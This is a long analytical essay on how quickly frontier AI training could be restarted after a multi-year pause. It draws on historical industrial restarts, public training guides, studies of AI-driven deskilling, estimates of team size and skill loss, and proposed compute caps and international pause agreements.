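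People relearn by trying things, so they relearn more slowly when each failed attempt takes a lot of time or money. A faulty weld in a reactor can take years to fix, and more than three years passed between the first two Artemis flights. Small AI experiments are far quicker and cheaper to repeat, and even a large training run that fails leaves the chips intact.

It also helps to rebuild the old product before trying a new one. Raytheon copied the 40-year-old Stinger missile, while EDF and the owners of Vogtle tried to restart an industry with a design their builders had never used. An AI company that began by retraining its last model would face a problem more like the Stinger's missing sensor, because the original chips would probably be worn out and no longer on sale.

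Regulators can lose experience too, or have none to begin with. Governments that had banned frontier training for years would probably allow it again only under a licence, and their inspectors might never have seen a large training run. The French dispute over pressure equipment suggests that licensing by inexperienced inspectors could cause long delays even if the engineers had forgotten nothing.

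| Condition | Frontier AI after 10 years | Frontier AI after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related work continues | good if small training runs stay legal, otherwise poor | the same |
| Veterans available | good | mixed |
| Help from abroad | poor if the pause is worldwide | poor if the pause is worldwide |
| Failed attempts cheap to repeat | good for small runs, mixed for the largest | the same |
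| Old product can be rebuilt | mixed | mixed to poor |
| Regulators know the work | poor | poor |

These scores apply only if data centres and a chip industry still exist. In that case, a restart after ten years would probably resemble the Stinger more than Flamanville, with veterans training new staff and the longest delays coming from hardware and permits. After 30 years the comparison is less reliable, because fewer veterans would remain and no Stinger line was ever idle for that long.

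### The restarts that failed

The comparison makes restarting look more reliable than it is, because all five of its projects eventually produced something. American builders began four reactors in 2013, two at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. All four had the same design and main contractor. The owners of the V.C. Summer reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Looking only at Vogtle would show that an American restart took seven years longer than planned, but miss that half the reactors begun that year were never finished.

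Counting only Artemis would likewise leave out two failed attempts to return people to the Moon. President George H. W. Bush proposed a return in 1989, but Congress would not fund it. His son, President George W. Bush, started another programme in 2004, with a landing planned by 2020, but President Obama cancelled it in 2010. Artemis later took over that programme's capsule.

Loidolt encountered this bias when studying missile production. A 2024 Pentagon press release listed weapons whose output had risen, which made the government's emergency spending seem to have worked. Once Loidolt added the Stinger, whose production had stalled, the orders placed before the war looked like a better explanation than the spending.

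The cases are also biased in the other direction. Governments and companies order inquiries when a project goes badly wrong, so a factory that reopens after ten years without much trouble may leave no report. Most of the cases also come from defence, nuclear power and space, where safety rules are strict and each product is very expensive. Software firms must sometimes revive products after years of neglect, but hardly anyone documents how long it takes.

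The abandoned projects also suggest that a restart's success can depend on money. V.C. Summer's owners might have finished their reactors eventually, as Vogtle's did, but they decided it was no longer worth the cost. AI companies would face a similar choice if their first large runs after a pause failed. They would have good reason to keep trying if they expected revenues like those of 2026.

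## What can be relearned from documents, code and AI?

Missing drawings rarely held back the industries that restarted, and people restarting AI development would have even better documents, because whole training projects are public, including their code and data. They might also have today's AI systems, which can explain the work and do part of it. A capable engineer with no frontier experience could learn a great deal without a teacher, though mostly about models much smaller than those at the frontier.

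### The public record

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has published two of the fullest guides. Its Ultra-Scale Playbook explains how to spread training across many chips. It is nearly 100 pages long and draws on over 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. The second guide, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes how one language model was made, from the first decisions to the finished product. *How to Scale Your Model*, a Google DeepMind book about Google's own AI chips, explains how the chips exchange data, how to divide a model among them, and how to estimate the cost of training.

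Much of this is arithmetic that a careful reader can learn alone. For example, a common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting intermediate results. A model with 3 billion parameters therefore needs 48 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3, needs about 6,500 gigabytes, or at least 81 of those GPUs.

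Open projects supply material to practise on. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, comes with the full training and evaluation software, the datasets, and copies of the model from different stages. A Tokyo team went further with *SwaFlow* (2026), a set of experimental language models. It released 386 saved states from its training runs, most 40 billion tokens apart, and the exact order of the training data.

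Anyone can load one of those states and continue training from it. An engineer with a modest cluster could start in the middle of a run, introduce a fault and watch what happens to the prediction error. That would be closer to real experience than reading Meta's OPT-175B logbook. The Tokyo team itself relied on public material, building its software on an open training library and using an open collection of text.

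### An outside team's model

A team outside the frontier laboratories used published methods to build SmolLM3, the model in Hugging Face's second guide. The model has 3 billion parameters, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, and competed with the best open models of its size when it came out in July 2025. The main training run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. Experiments and debugging took another 161,280 GPU-hours, more than a third of the total.

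The computing would have cost $0.9–1.3 million, assuming a rental price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. In a forum thread about the guide, one reader guessed that the whole project cost $3–5 million, including 12 engineers' work for at least three months. Hugging Face had not confirmed that figure, but it is plausible once salaries are included.

The SmolLM3 team also ran into a fault that no guide had prepared it for. After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than a smaller Hugging Face model had done at the same stage. The engineers found that chips sharing a piece of the model had all started from the same random numbers, and they had to begin the run again. They noticed the problem because they had an earlier model of their own for comparison. A new team would not have one, but it could now compare its progress with the saved states and logs that open projects publish.

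SmolLM3 is weaker evidence about complete beginners because Hugging Face had trained language models before. The project was also small by frontier standards, as Meta used about 190 times as much computation to train Llama 3.

Other teams have adapted open methods to different hardware. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on AMD chips, whereas most open projects use Nvidia's. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. On average, it matched or beat open models with a similar number of active parameters. This is encouraging for a restart after a long pause, when engineers might have to adapt old methods to new chips.

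### What the record omits

Published reports make training look tidier than it is. Lewis Tunstall, who helped write Hugging Face's second guide, said in the abstract for a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the important decisions never appear in the final paper. To help fill that gap, the guide describes failures and late-night debugging, but it can cover only the runs its authors worked on.

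The code a developer releases may not be the code it used. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, draws on the criteria of a transparency index. One criterion credits a developer for code that lets outsiders train and run its model, even if the developer uses different code internally. A newcomer could have working software and still lack years of fixes that the developer kept private.

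The largest gap in what can be relearned from documents, code and AI is how to work at scale. An engineer can learn how to divide up a model from a run on 512 GPUs, but some network faults and silent errors appear only across many thousands of chips. The companies with the most experience at that size also publish the least about it. As a rough guess, a good software engineer with steady access to a small cluster could learn to train a respectable small model in six months to a year. Learning to run a frontier-sized job would take longer, and most of that learning could happen only during such a job.

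### How much of the work AI already does

Unlike a document, an AI model trained on manuals, code and forum threads can apply what they contain to the problem an engineer is working on. AI laboratories already use models this way on a large scale.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by its model, Claude | low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | over 90% in September 2026 |
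| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times in April–June 2026 | over 45 times in July–September 2026 |
| Share of Google's new code generated by AI | 50% in autumn 2025 | 75% in April 2026 |

The earlier Anthropic figures come from the company's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The latest are from Anthropic's updated share prospectus, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Google's figures are from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which also reports that engineers approve the code.

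The jump from 8 to 45 times may partly reflect a change of measure. The first figure is for a typical engineer, while the second is an average that a few people running many AI agents at once could pull up. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs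 but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

The result for training-run checks matters most for a restart, because judging whether a noisy run is healthy was one of the skills that seemed hardest to write down. An agent might still miss an obscure fault such as the one in GPT-4.5, but an inexperienced team using one would have something like a colleague who had seen many runs before.

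*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested how well agents use written know-how. The researchers collected 908 documents (about 937,000 words) from open projects on reinforcement learning. They condensed these into a 20,000-word reference, and then into short files on topics such as diagnosing training that fails without an error message. Agents used the files while training models for mathematics and programming tests.

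On the hardest mathematics test, an agent consulted the files about 60 times per run. When a person guided its first decision, it consulted them about twice, perhaps because a good start prevented most problems. The agents also had instructions for adding their own lessons in the same format, but none did, so a restarting team would have to make sure that somebody recorded what it learned.

### A pause with and without today's models

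If a ten-year pause banned training more capable models but let people keep running existing ones, those models' skills would not fade, because a model's parameters are a file that a laboratory can store and copy exactly. An engineer returning in the tenth year could ask the model to explain old code, write a missing program or monitor the first new training run. Raytheon had to find retired workers in their seventies to do that kind of teaching.

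A public model may never have learned a company's private methods, so the company would need to save its code, experiment records and internal discussions for the model to read, as well as the model itself. It would also need working chips, though running an assistant takes far fewer than training a frontier model. Heavy use is still expensive. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A team that was only relearning old methods could presumably spend much less.

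If governments withdrew today's models as well, returning engineers would lose this help when they needed it most. Many would have to write by hand the kind of code they had left to AI before the pause. The Next Web reported that one Anthropic engineer had not written a line of code in five months. Returning engineers might also find their own company's software hard to follow. At 45 times the 2024 rate, an engineer contributes as much code in three months as they would have in 11 years, and people are unlikely to have read all of it as closely as they used to read a colleague's work.

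A withdrawal would probably be incomplete. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but thousands of people may have copies of a downloadable model. The guides and open code would also survive. Still, the rule on existing models could affect a restart as much as several extra years of forgetting would.

### Doctors who used AI

The same AI assistant could weaken the skills of people who rely on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

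*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, some examinations used AI and others didn't, depending on the date. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

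The share of unassisted examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

A decline this fast can't be ordinary skill decay, because the doctors were still examining patients without AI. They may have become less watchful. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used this kind of software. Zhou also points out that the Polish researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find, and that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

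A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
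|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final result differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the odds were 7% lower at the end, with a margin of error of 24% lower to 12% higher. A 31% fall, as in Poland, is outside that range, but the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from a difference of opinion between rival groups.

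Learning with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that AI-assisted training improved the quality of trainees' later examinations, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Experienced people probably don't lose much skill after a few months with AI, but we can't tell from these studies what would happen after ten years.

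### Programmers who learned with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers as part of a research programme at Anthropic. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with it, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

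The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is 15%, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17%. This is a large effect (0.74 standard deviations), and a gap this size would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The score gap was widest on debugging, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them.

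How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
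| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the keener learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the exercises, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the work themselves to reduce learning even more.

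*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different experiment. People solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse after the AI was removed.

### Could the pool weaken without a pause?

The number of frontier technical staff could keep growing while the number who can do the work without AI falls. At least 82% of Anthropic's September 2026 staff had joined since the end of 2024, and AI has been writing a growing share of the company's code for almost all of that time. Many of the new engineers learned to program elsewhere before AI could do it for them, but they have learned Anthropic's own systems with Claude available to help.

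New researchers may lose the most from automation, because an automated intern does the small, well-defined tasks that once taught beginners how experiments go wrong. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is also disrupting Google Summer of Code, which brings new contributors into open-source projects, and that this makes human mentors more important.

Some skills may also improve. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments than before, so a newcomer may see more results in a year than an earlier recruit saw in three. That could build good judgement about which ideas work, even as the ability to debug by hand declines. Such judgement is probably worth more than debugging skill while AI remains available, but debugging skill would matter if the models were withdrawn or made a mistake that only a person could catch.

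Selection can protect some of the pool of experts. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants in two major contests that ban AI. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice. A laboratory could likewise test job candidates without AI.

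It is hard to keep people from using AI, even for an hour. In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, 25 to 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings.

The laboratories' statistics would not reveal a decline in expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use show how people apply skills they already have, but give little evidence of whether anyone is gaining new ones. Anthropic's code output could rise another tenfold while its newest engineers learned less than their predecessors. A more useful test would be to give engineers the records of an old failed run once a year and see how many can find the fault without AI.

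## How few people are enough to start again?

In April 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, whose credits list about 280 people. But the engineer was describing a team with advantages that might not survive a pause, so a restart might need more people.

### Repeating GPT-4

Besides familiar code, those five to ten people would have had the training data, larger clusters than GPT-4 had needed, and hundreds of colleagues to ask for help. Weights & Biases says OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and fewer breakdowns largely because of the systems it had built for GPT-4.5.

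GPT-4 was also an old target, because OpenAI had since trained a harder model. After a pause, people would have to match the most difficult model anyone had ever trained. A closer comparison would be retraining GPT-4.5 just after finishing it, which would presumably take more than ten people.

Going beyond the frontier takes far more work than repeating an old result. GPT-4.5 took its team of hundreds about two years, including planning and small test runs, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a set of discussion notes. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the team could not have trained it on exactly the same software and systems as GPT-4, as quoted in the technical notes *GPT-4.5*. He also said that large runs almost always start with unresolved problems. A team repeating an old run would already know how to fix most of them.

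### Thirteen people at Arcee

Arcee AI, an American start-up, is a recent example of a small team learning to train a large model. From 2023 it adapted other companies' models for business customers, and 64 GPUs were enough for that work. In July 2025 it released its first model trained from scratch, which had 4.5 billion parameters. It then decided to build one about 90 times as large, Trinity Large, which it released in January 2026.

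Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, said in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 13 people worked every day on the company's 400-billion-parameter language model. The whole company had about 30 people, according to TechCrunch's *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*. Arcee gave up most of its customer work so that its researchers could concentrate on training the model.

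The team practised on two smaller models before starting the large one.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | GPUs | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 512 | just over 30 days |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 512 | about 45 days |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 2,048 | 33 days |

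The length of the last run comes from VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made*. VentureBeat also reports that the run cost $20 million, but Arcee says that figure covers four models, including salaries and data.

Arcee borrowed heavily from published work. The team spent about two months choosing a design from recent research, then modified an open training library. It used Muon, a newer optimisation method, partly because the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model, had already made it work at large scale. It left out two other new techniques to limit how many things it was changing at once.

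The first ten days of the large run still went badly. The training curves looked like those of the smaller models until about a trillion tokens, when parts of the network began to collapse. Atkins said the run was very stable after that.

The count of 13 leaves out the staff of two partner companies, who might double or triple the size of the team. According to Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, DatologyAI prepared the data and generated 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and Prime Intellect supplied the cluster and helped the team use it.

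Trinity Large was also well short of the frontier. Arcee aimed to match GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model from July 2025, because it expected its own design to be six months old by the time the model was finished. The main training run took 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, assuming about six per parameter per token. Meta used about 29 times as many for Llama 3. Atkins said there was much more to do on reinforcement learning, and that the model could not yet make long chains of tool calls before answering.

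The next table compares Arcee with other teams, including the one that built Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

| Project | People | Time | Earlier experience | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 again (estimate) | 5–10 | no estimate | GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | repeat an old model |
| SmolLM3 | about 12, by an outsider's guess | at least 3 months | earlier language models | compete with small open models |
| Trinity Large | 13, plus partners | 6 months | one small model and two years of post-training | match an existing open model |
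| GPT-4.5 | hundreds | about 2 years | GPT-4 | go beyond the frontier |

OpenAI had the most experience and still needed by far the largest team for GPT-4.5, so inexperience can't be the main reason frontier teams are so large. The novelty and scale of the work seem to matter more.

### How quickly do newcomers become useful?

David Luan thinks a junior engineer can join the top ranks of AI researchers in three to four years, according to Telecomlive's *Amazon's AGI lab head David Luan has a tip for junior engineers*. He advises choosing a narrow area where "nobody has the answer" and becoming the world's expert in it.

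Most members of a restart team would not need to be that good. But Luan's advice depends on the newcomer having open problems to work on and enough computing power to test ideas. A strict pause would take much of that away, so the three to four years might not begin until training resumed.

Hiring patterns suggest that people can do useful work much sooner. Anthropic hires many people with no background in machine learning, and Chinese developers recruit students and recent graduates. But these companies can choose from many applicants, so an ordinary graduate would probably learn more slowly.

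The estimates below are for a strong programmer who is new to AI and joins an active project with experienced colleagues.

| Stage | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Useful under supervision | 3–6 months |
| Able to handle part of a large run alone | 1–2 years |
| Able to lead a major part of a run | 3–5 years |

If each experienced person brings m newcomers a year up to the middle stage, and those newcomers then start teaching others, a group of N<sub>0</sub> people grows to this size after t years:

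N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> × (1 + m)<sup>t</sup>

If each teacher trained one newcomer a year, 20 veterans would become a team of 50 in about 16 months. If each trained one every two years, it would take about 27 months. So a shortage of teachers could delay a restart by a year or two, but the shortage would ease quickly once work began.

### Fifty experts in 2014

For decades most AI researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, while a few groups kept training small networks and teaching students. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* credits three researchers, helped by powerful new hardware, with ending this slump in the early 2010s. The three usually named are Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York.

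Much of what they knew passed from person to person. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* describes a field with a "strong oral tradition", in which networks needed some fiddling to work well.

In January 2014 Bengio estimated that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Many of them were still graduate students, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014). He counted about a dozen at DeepMind, which Google had just bought for a reported $400 million or more.

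Bengio planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year. If a doctorate takes five years, he would then train three new experts a year instead of less than one.

The field has since grown by about 16% a year if we compare Bengio's 50 people with the middle estimate of 350 lead experts today, or about 47% a year if we compare them with today's 7,500 frontier technical staff. Bengio probably had in mind people more like the lead experts, though many of his 50 had little leadership experience.

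A few dozen people were enough to restart a field, but their job was easier than restarting frontier AI would be. Hinton and two students built the network that won over many sceptics in 2012, and they trained it on two GPUs. The few dozen researchers also never had to stop their research, so they kept using their skills and could add to what they knew.

We also know about these groups because their approach succeeded. Other small groups must have spent years preserving unfashionable methods that nobody ended up needing, or given up and left little trace.

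### Can a group be too small to keep a skill?

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives a formal argument that a group can lose a skill simply by becoming too small. Henrich developed it to explain the archaeology of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Tasmanian bone tools had become rarer over several thousand years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

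In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of them end up somewhat worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next learners copy the best of those. From one round of learning to the next, average skill changes by:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the best person's skill, β is how much the copies vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. A larger group has a better chance of producing someone exceptional, which is why N helps. Setting the change to zero gives the critical size of the group:

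N\* = e<sup>α/β − ε</sup>

Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* gives an example with α at 30 and β at 15. The critical size is then e<sup>2 − 0.577</sup>, or 4.15, so a group of four would slowly lose the skill and a group of five would improve it.

The threshold rises steeply for skills that are harder to copy. It is about 620 people when α is seven times β, and about 4,550 when α is nine times β. The table shows how much average skill changes each round for those two ratios, with β set to 1.

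| Learners | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 350 | −0.6 | −2.6 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. A group of that size would keep an easier skill and gradually lose a harder one. This fits evidence that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

### Objections to the model

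In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, Read (2006) argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. On this view, people drop a skill because they have changed how they get food or adopted other technology, and a shortage of experts has little to do with it. Read and Andersson later objected, in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, that the model works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

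In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues challenged both the assumptions and the evidence behind the view that larger populations sustain more complex cultures. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. If everyone learned only that way, population size would make no reliable difference to cultural complexity.

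Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by showing that the critical size stays the same if people mostly copy their parents and occasionally copy the best person. The dispute is therefore about whether people copy the best person at all. AI engineers seek out the best methods and colleagues, so the assumption that they do is more plausible for them than for the societies Vaesen and colleagues discuss.

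The Tasmanian evidence is a more serious problem. Vaesen and colleagues point out that bone points were easy to make, and that Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. They also found eight studies that tested the effect of population size alongside other possible causes, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex technology.

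They add that people can respond to a loss of skill by practising more, which the model doesn't allow for. A small AI team could do the same if it had enough computing time.

### Why code weakens the model

Henrich notes that α and β are both zero if people can copy something perfectly. The average then stays the same whatever the group's size. Training code is close to that case, since ten people can keep an exact copy as easily as 10,000 can. The model could still apply to skills that engineers pick up from colleagues, such as judging whether a strange training curve is a bad sign, but nobody has measured α or β for such skills.

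Written records also let a later team learn from people it never met. In the model, each round of learners can copy only the people in the round before, so if a skill fades for two rounds, its best version is gone. An AI team could instead go back to the logs and saved models from before the pause.

The length of the pause also matters, because skill in Henrich's model falls over repeated rounds of learning, and in Tasmania a round was roughly a generation. After a ten-year pause, most of today's experts would still be of working age, so a restart team could learn from them directly. After 40 years, the skill might have passed through one or two rounds. The model gives good reason to worry about handing down unwritten skills to a very small group, but we can't use it to work out the minimum number of people for a restart.

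### The smallest team that could restart

A better way to estimate the smallest workable team is to count the people needed for each of the six major parts of a frontier run, from data to evaluation. OpenAI's estimate of five to ten people allows only one or two for each part. A restart team would need more, because its members would be out of practice, someone would have to watch the run at night, and the work shouldn't stop if one person resigns.

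A team with three or four people for each part has about 20 people, and a team with eight for each has about 50. The table gives rough estimates for a single team trying to match the best model from before the pause within about two years of starting.

| What survives | Smallest team | Veterans in it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data, logs and chips that run the old code | 20–50 | 6–12 |
| Code, data and logs, but only new kinds of chip | 40–100 | 10–20 |
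| Only published methods, code and data | 100–200 | 10–20 |

The full range is therefore 20 to 200 people, with a middle estimate of about 50. Even 200 people would be less than 3% of today's frontier technical staff. The estimates of team size are judgements, and the last row is the least certain because no outside team has matched the frontier using only public material.

These ranges are for a team with enough money and a working data centre. They leave out the people who make the chips, run the data centre or supply data, as does the count of 13 at Arcee. They also assume that the team can still use today's AI models to write code and check training runs. If governments had withdrawn those models, the team's size would probably need to be in the upper half of each range.

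At least one or two of the veterans should have experience keeping a training job running across tens of thousands of chips. A team with no veterans might still succeed, since Arcee's team had never trained anything nearly as large as Trinity Large before. But a team without veterans should expect more failed runs, and at frontier scale each failure could cost far more than Arcee's entire project.

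## How far would a long pause shrink the pool?

How far the pool would shrink depends mostly on what work stays legal. A wait of a few months between models would barely affect it. If governments capped only the largest training runs, today's 7,500 frontier technical staff and a modest number of newcomers would be equivalent to about 4,900 fully practised experts after 15 years. If governments also restricted research, that number would be about 2,200 after 15 years and about 330 after 40. These are middle estimates with wide ranges.

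### A wait between models

The mildest current proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a legal speed limit instead. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build a stronger one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait.

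The wait restricts what a company can do with its newest model, but its engineers can continue their research using older ones. Even if they all stopped work for 90 days, they would lose only about 7% of their skill under the middle estimate of decay, and they would soon recover it.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 of the company's technical staff are moving from capability research to security, safeguards and alignment (making models behave as intended). If a quarter of Anthropic's 5,300 employees work on training, about 8% of the training staff are moving. Their new jobs use many of the same skills, and they could move back within days.

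*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Those limits would change over time, so they too would probably keep experts employed. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate and argues that developers need to stop.

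### A cap on large training runs

A cap would ban only training runs above a certain size. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which took about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, would be legal. Arcee's Trinity Large took slightly more than that limit, and Llama 3 took 38 times as much as the limit. Engineers could still practise most of the work, but not the part that needs tens of thousands of chips.

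A fixed cap would hold back AI less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match a 2026 model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> in just over four years:

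ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years

Governments could lower the cap to keep pace, but after five years it would be down to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a run of that size in about three days. By then the cap would ban most of the practice that had maintained the experts' skills.

A cap might slow progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to evidence that the benefits of several important methods depend on the scale of training. Researchers who couldn't test ideas at full scale would miss some of these methods. But a cap would have to slow progress enormously to hold AI roughly where it is for 15 years.

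### A cap plus limits on research

This is why Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict research as well. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto changes.

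| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | no approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> operations | banned |
| Over 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on a model from before the agreement | banned |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone with a small private cluster would find it hard to break the main limit. Companies could keep running existing models.

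The research limits would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered computers, and better AI chips. An international technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Teaching or publishing banned research would also be illegal. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal unless it also made AI more capable in general.

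To check that countries comply, inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and station auditors at former AI laboratories. The draft also protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and lets inspectors demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours. If a government later wanted to restart, it would already know where to find the experts from tracking their jobs.

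The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say a halt could last decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years
- experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- an internationally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously

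A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

### One formula for the pool

The effective pool is the number of people left after a pause, weighted by how much of their skill they retain:

E = N × a × r × s + n × w

- N is the number of experts when the pause starts.
- a is the share of them still alive and of working age.
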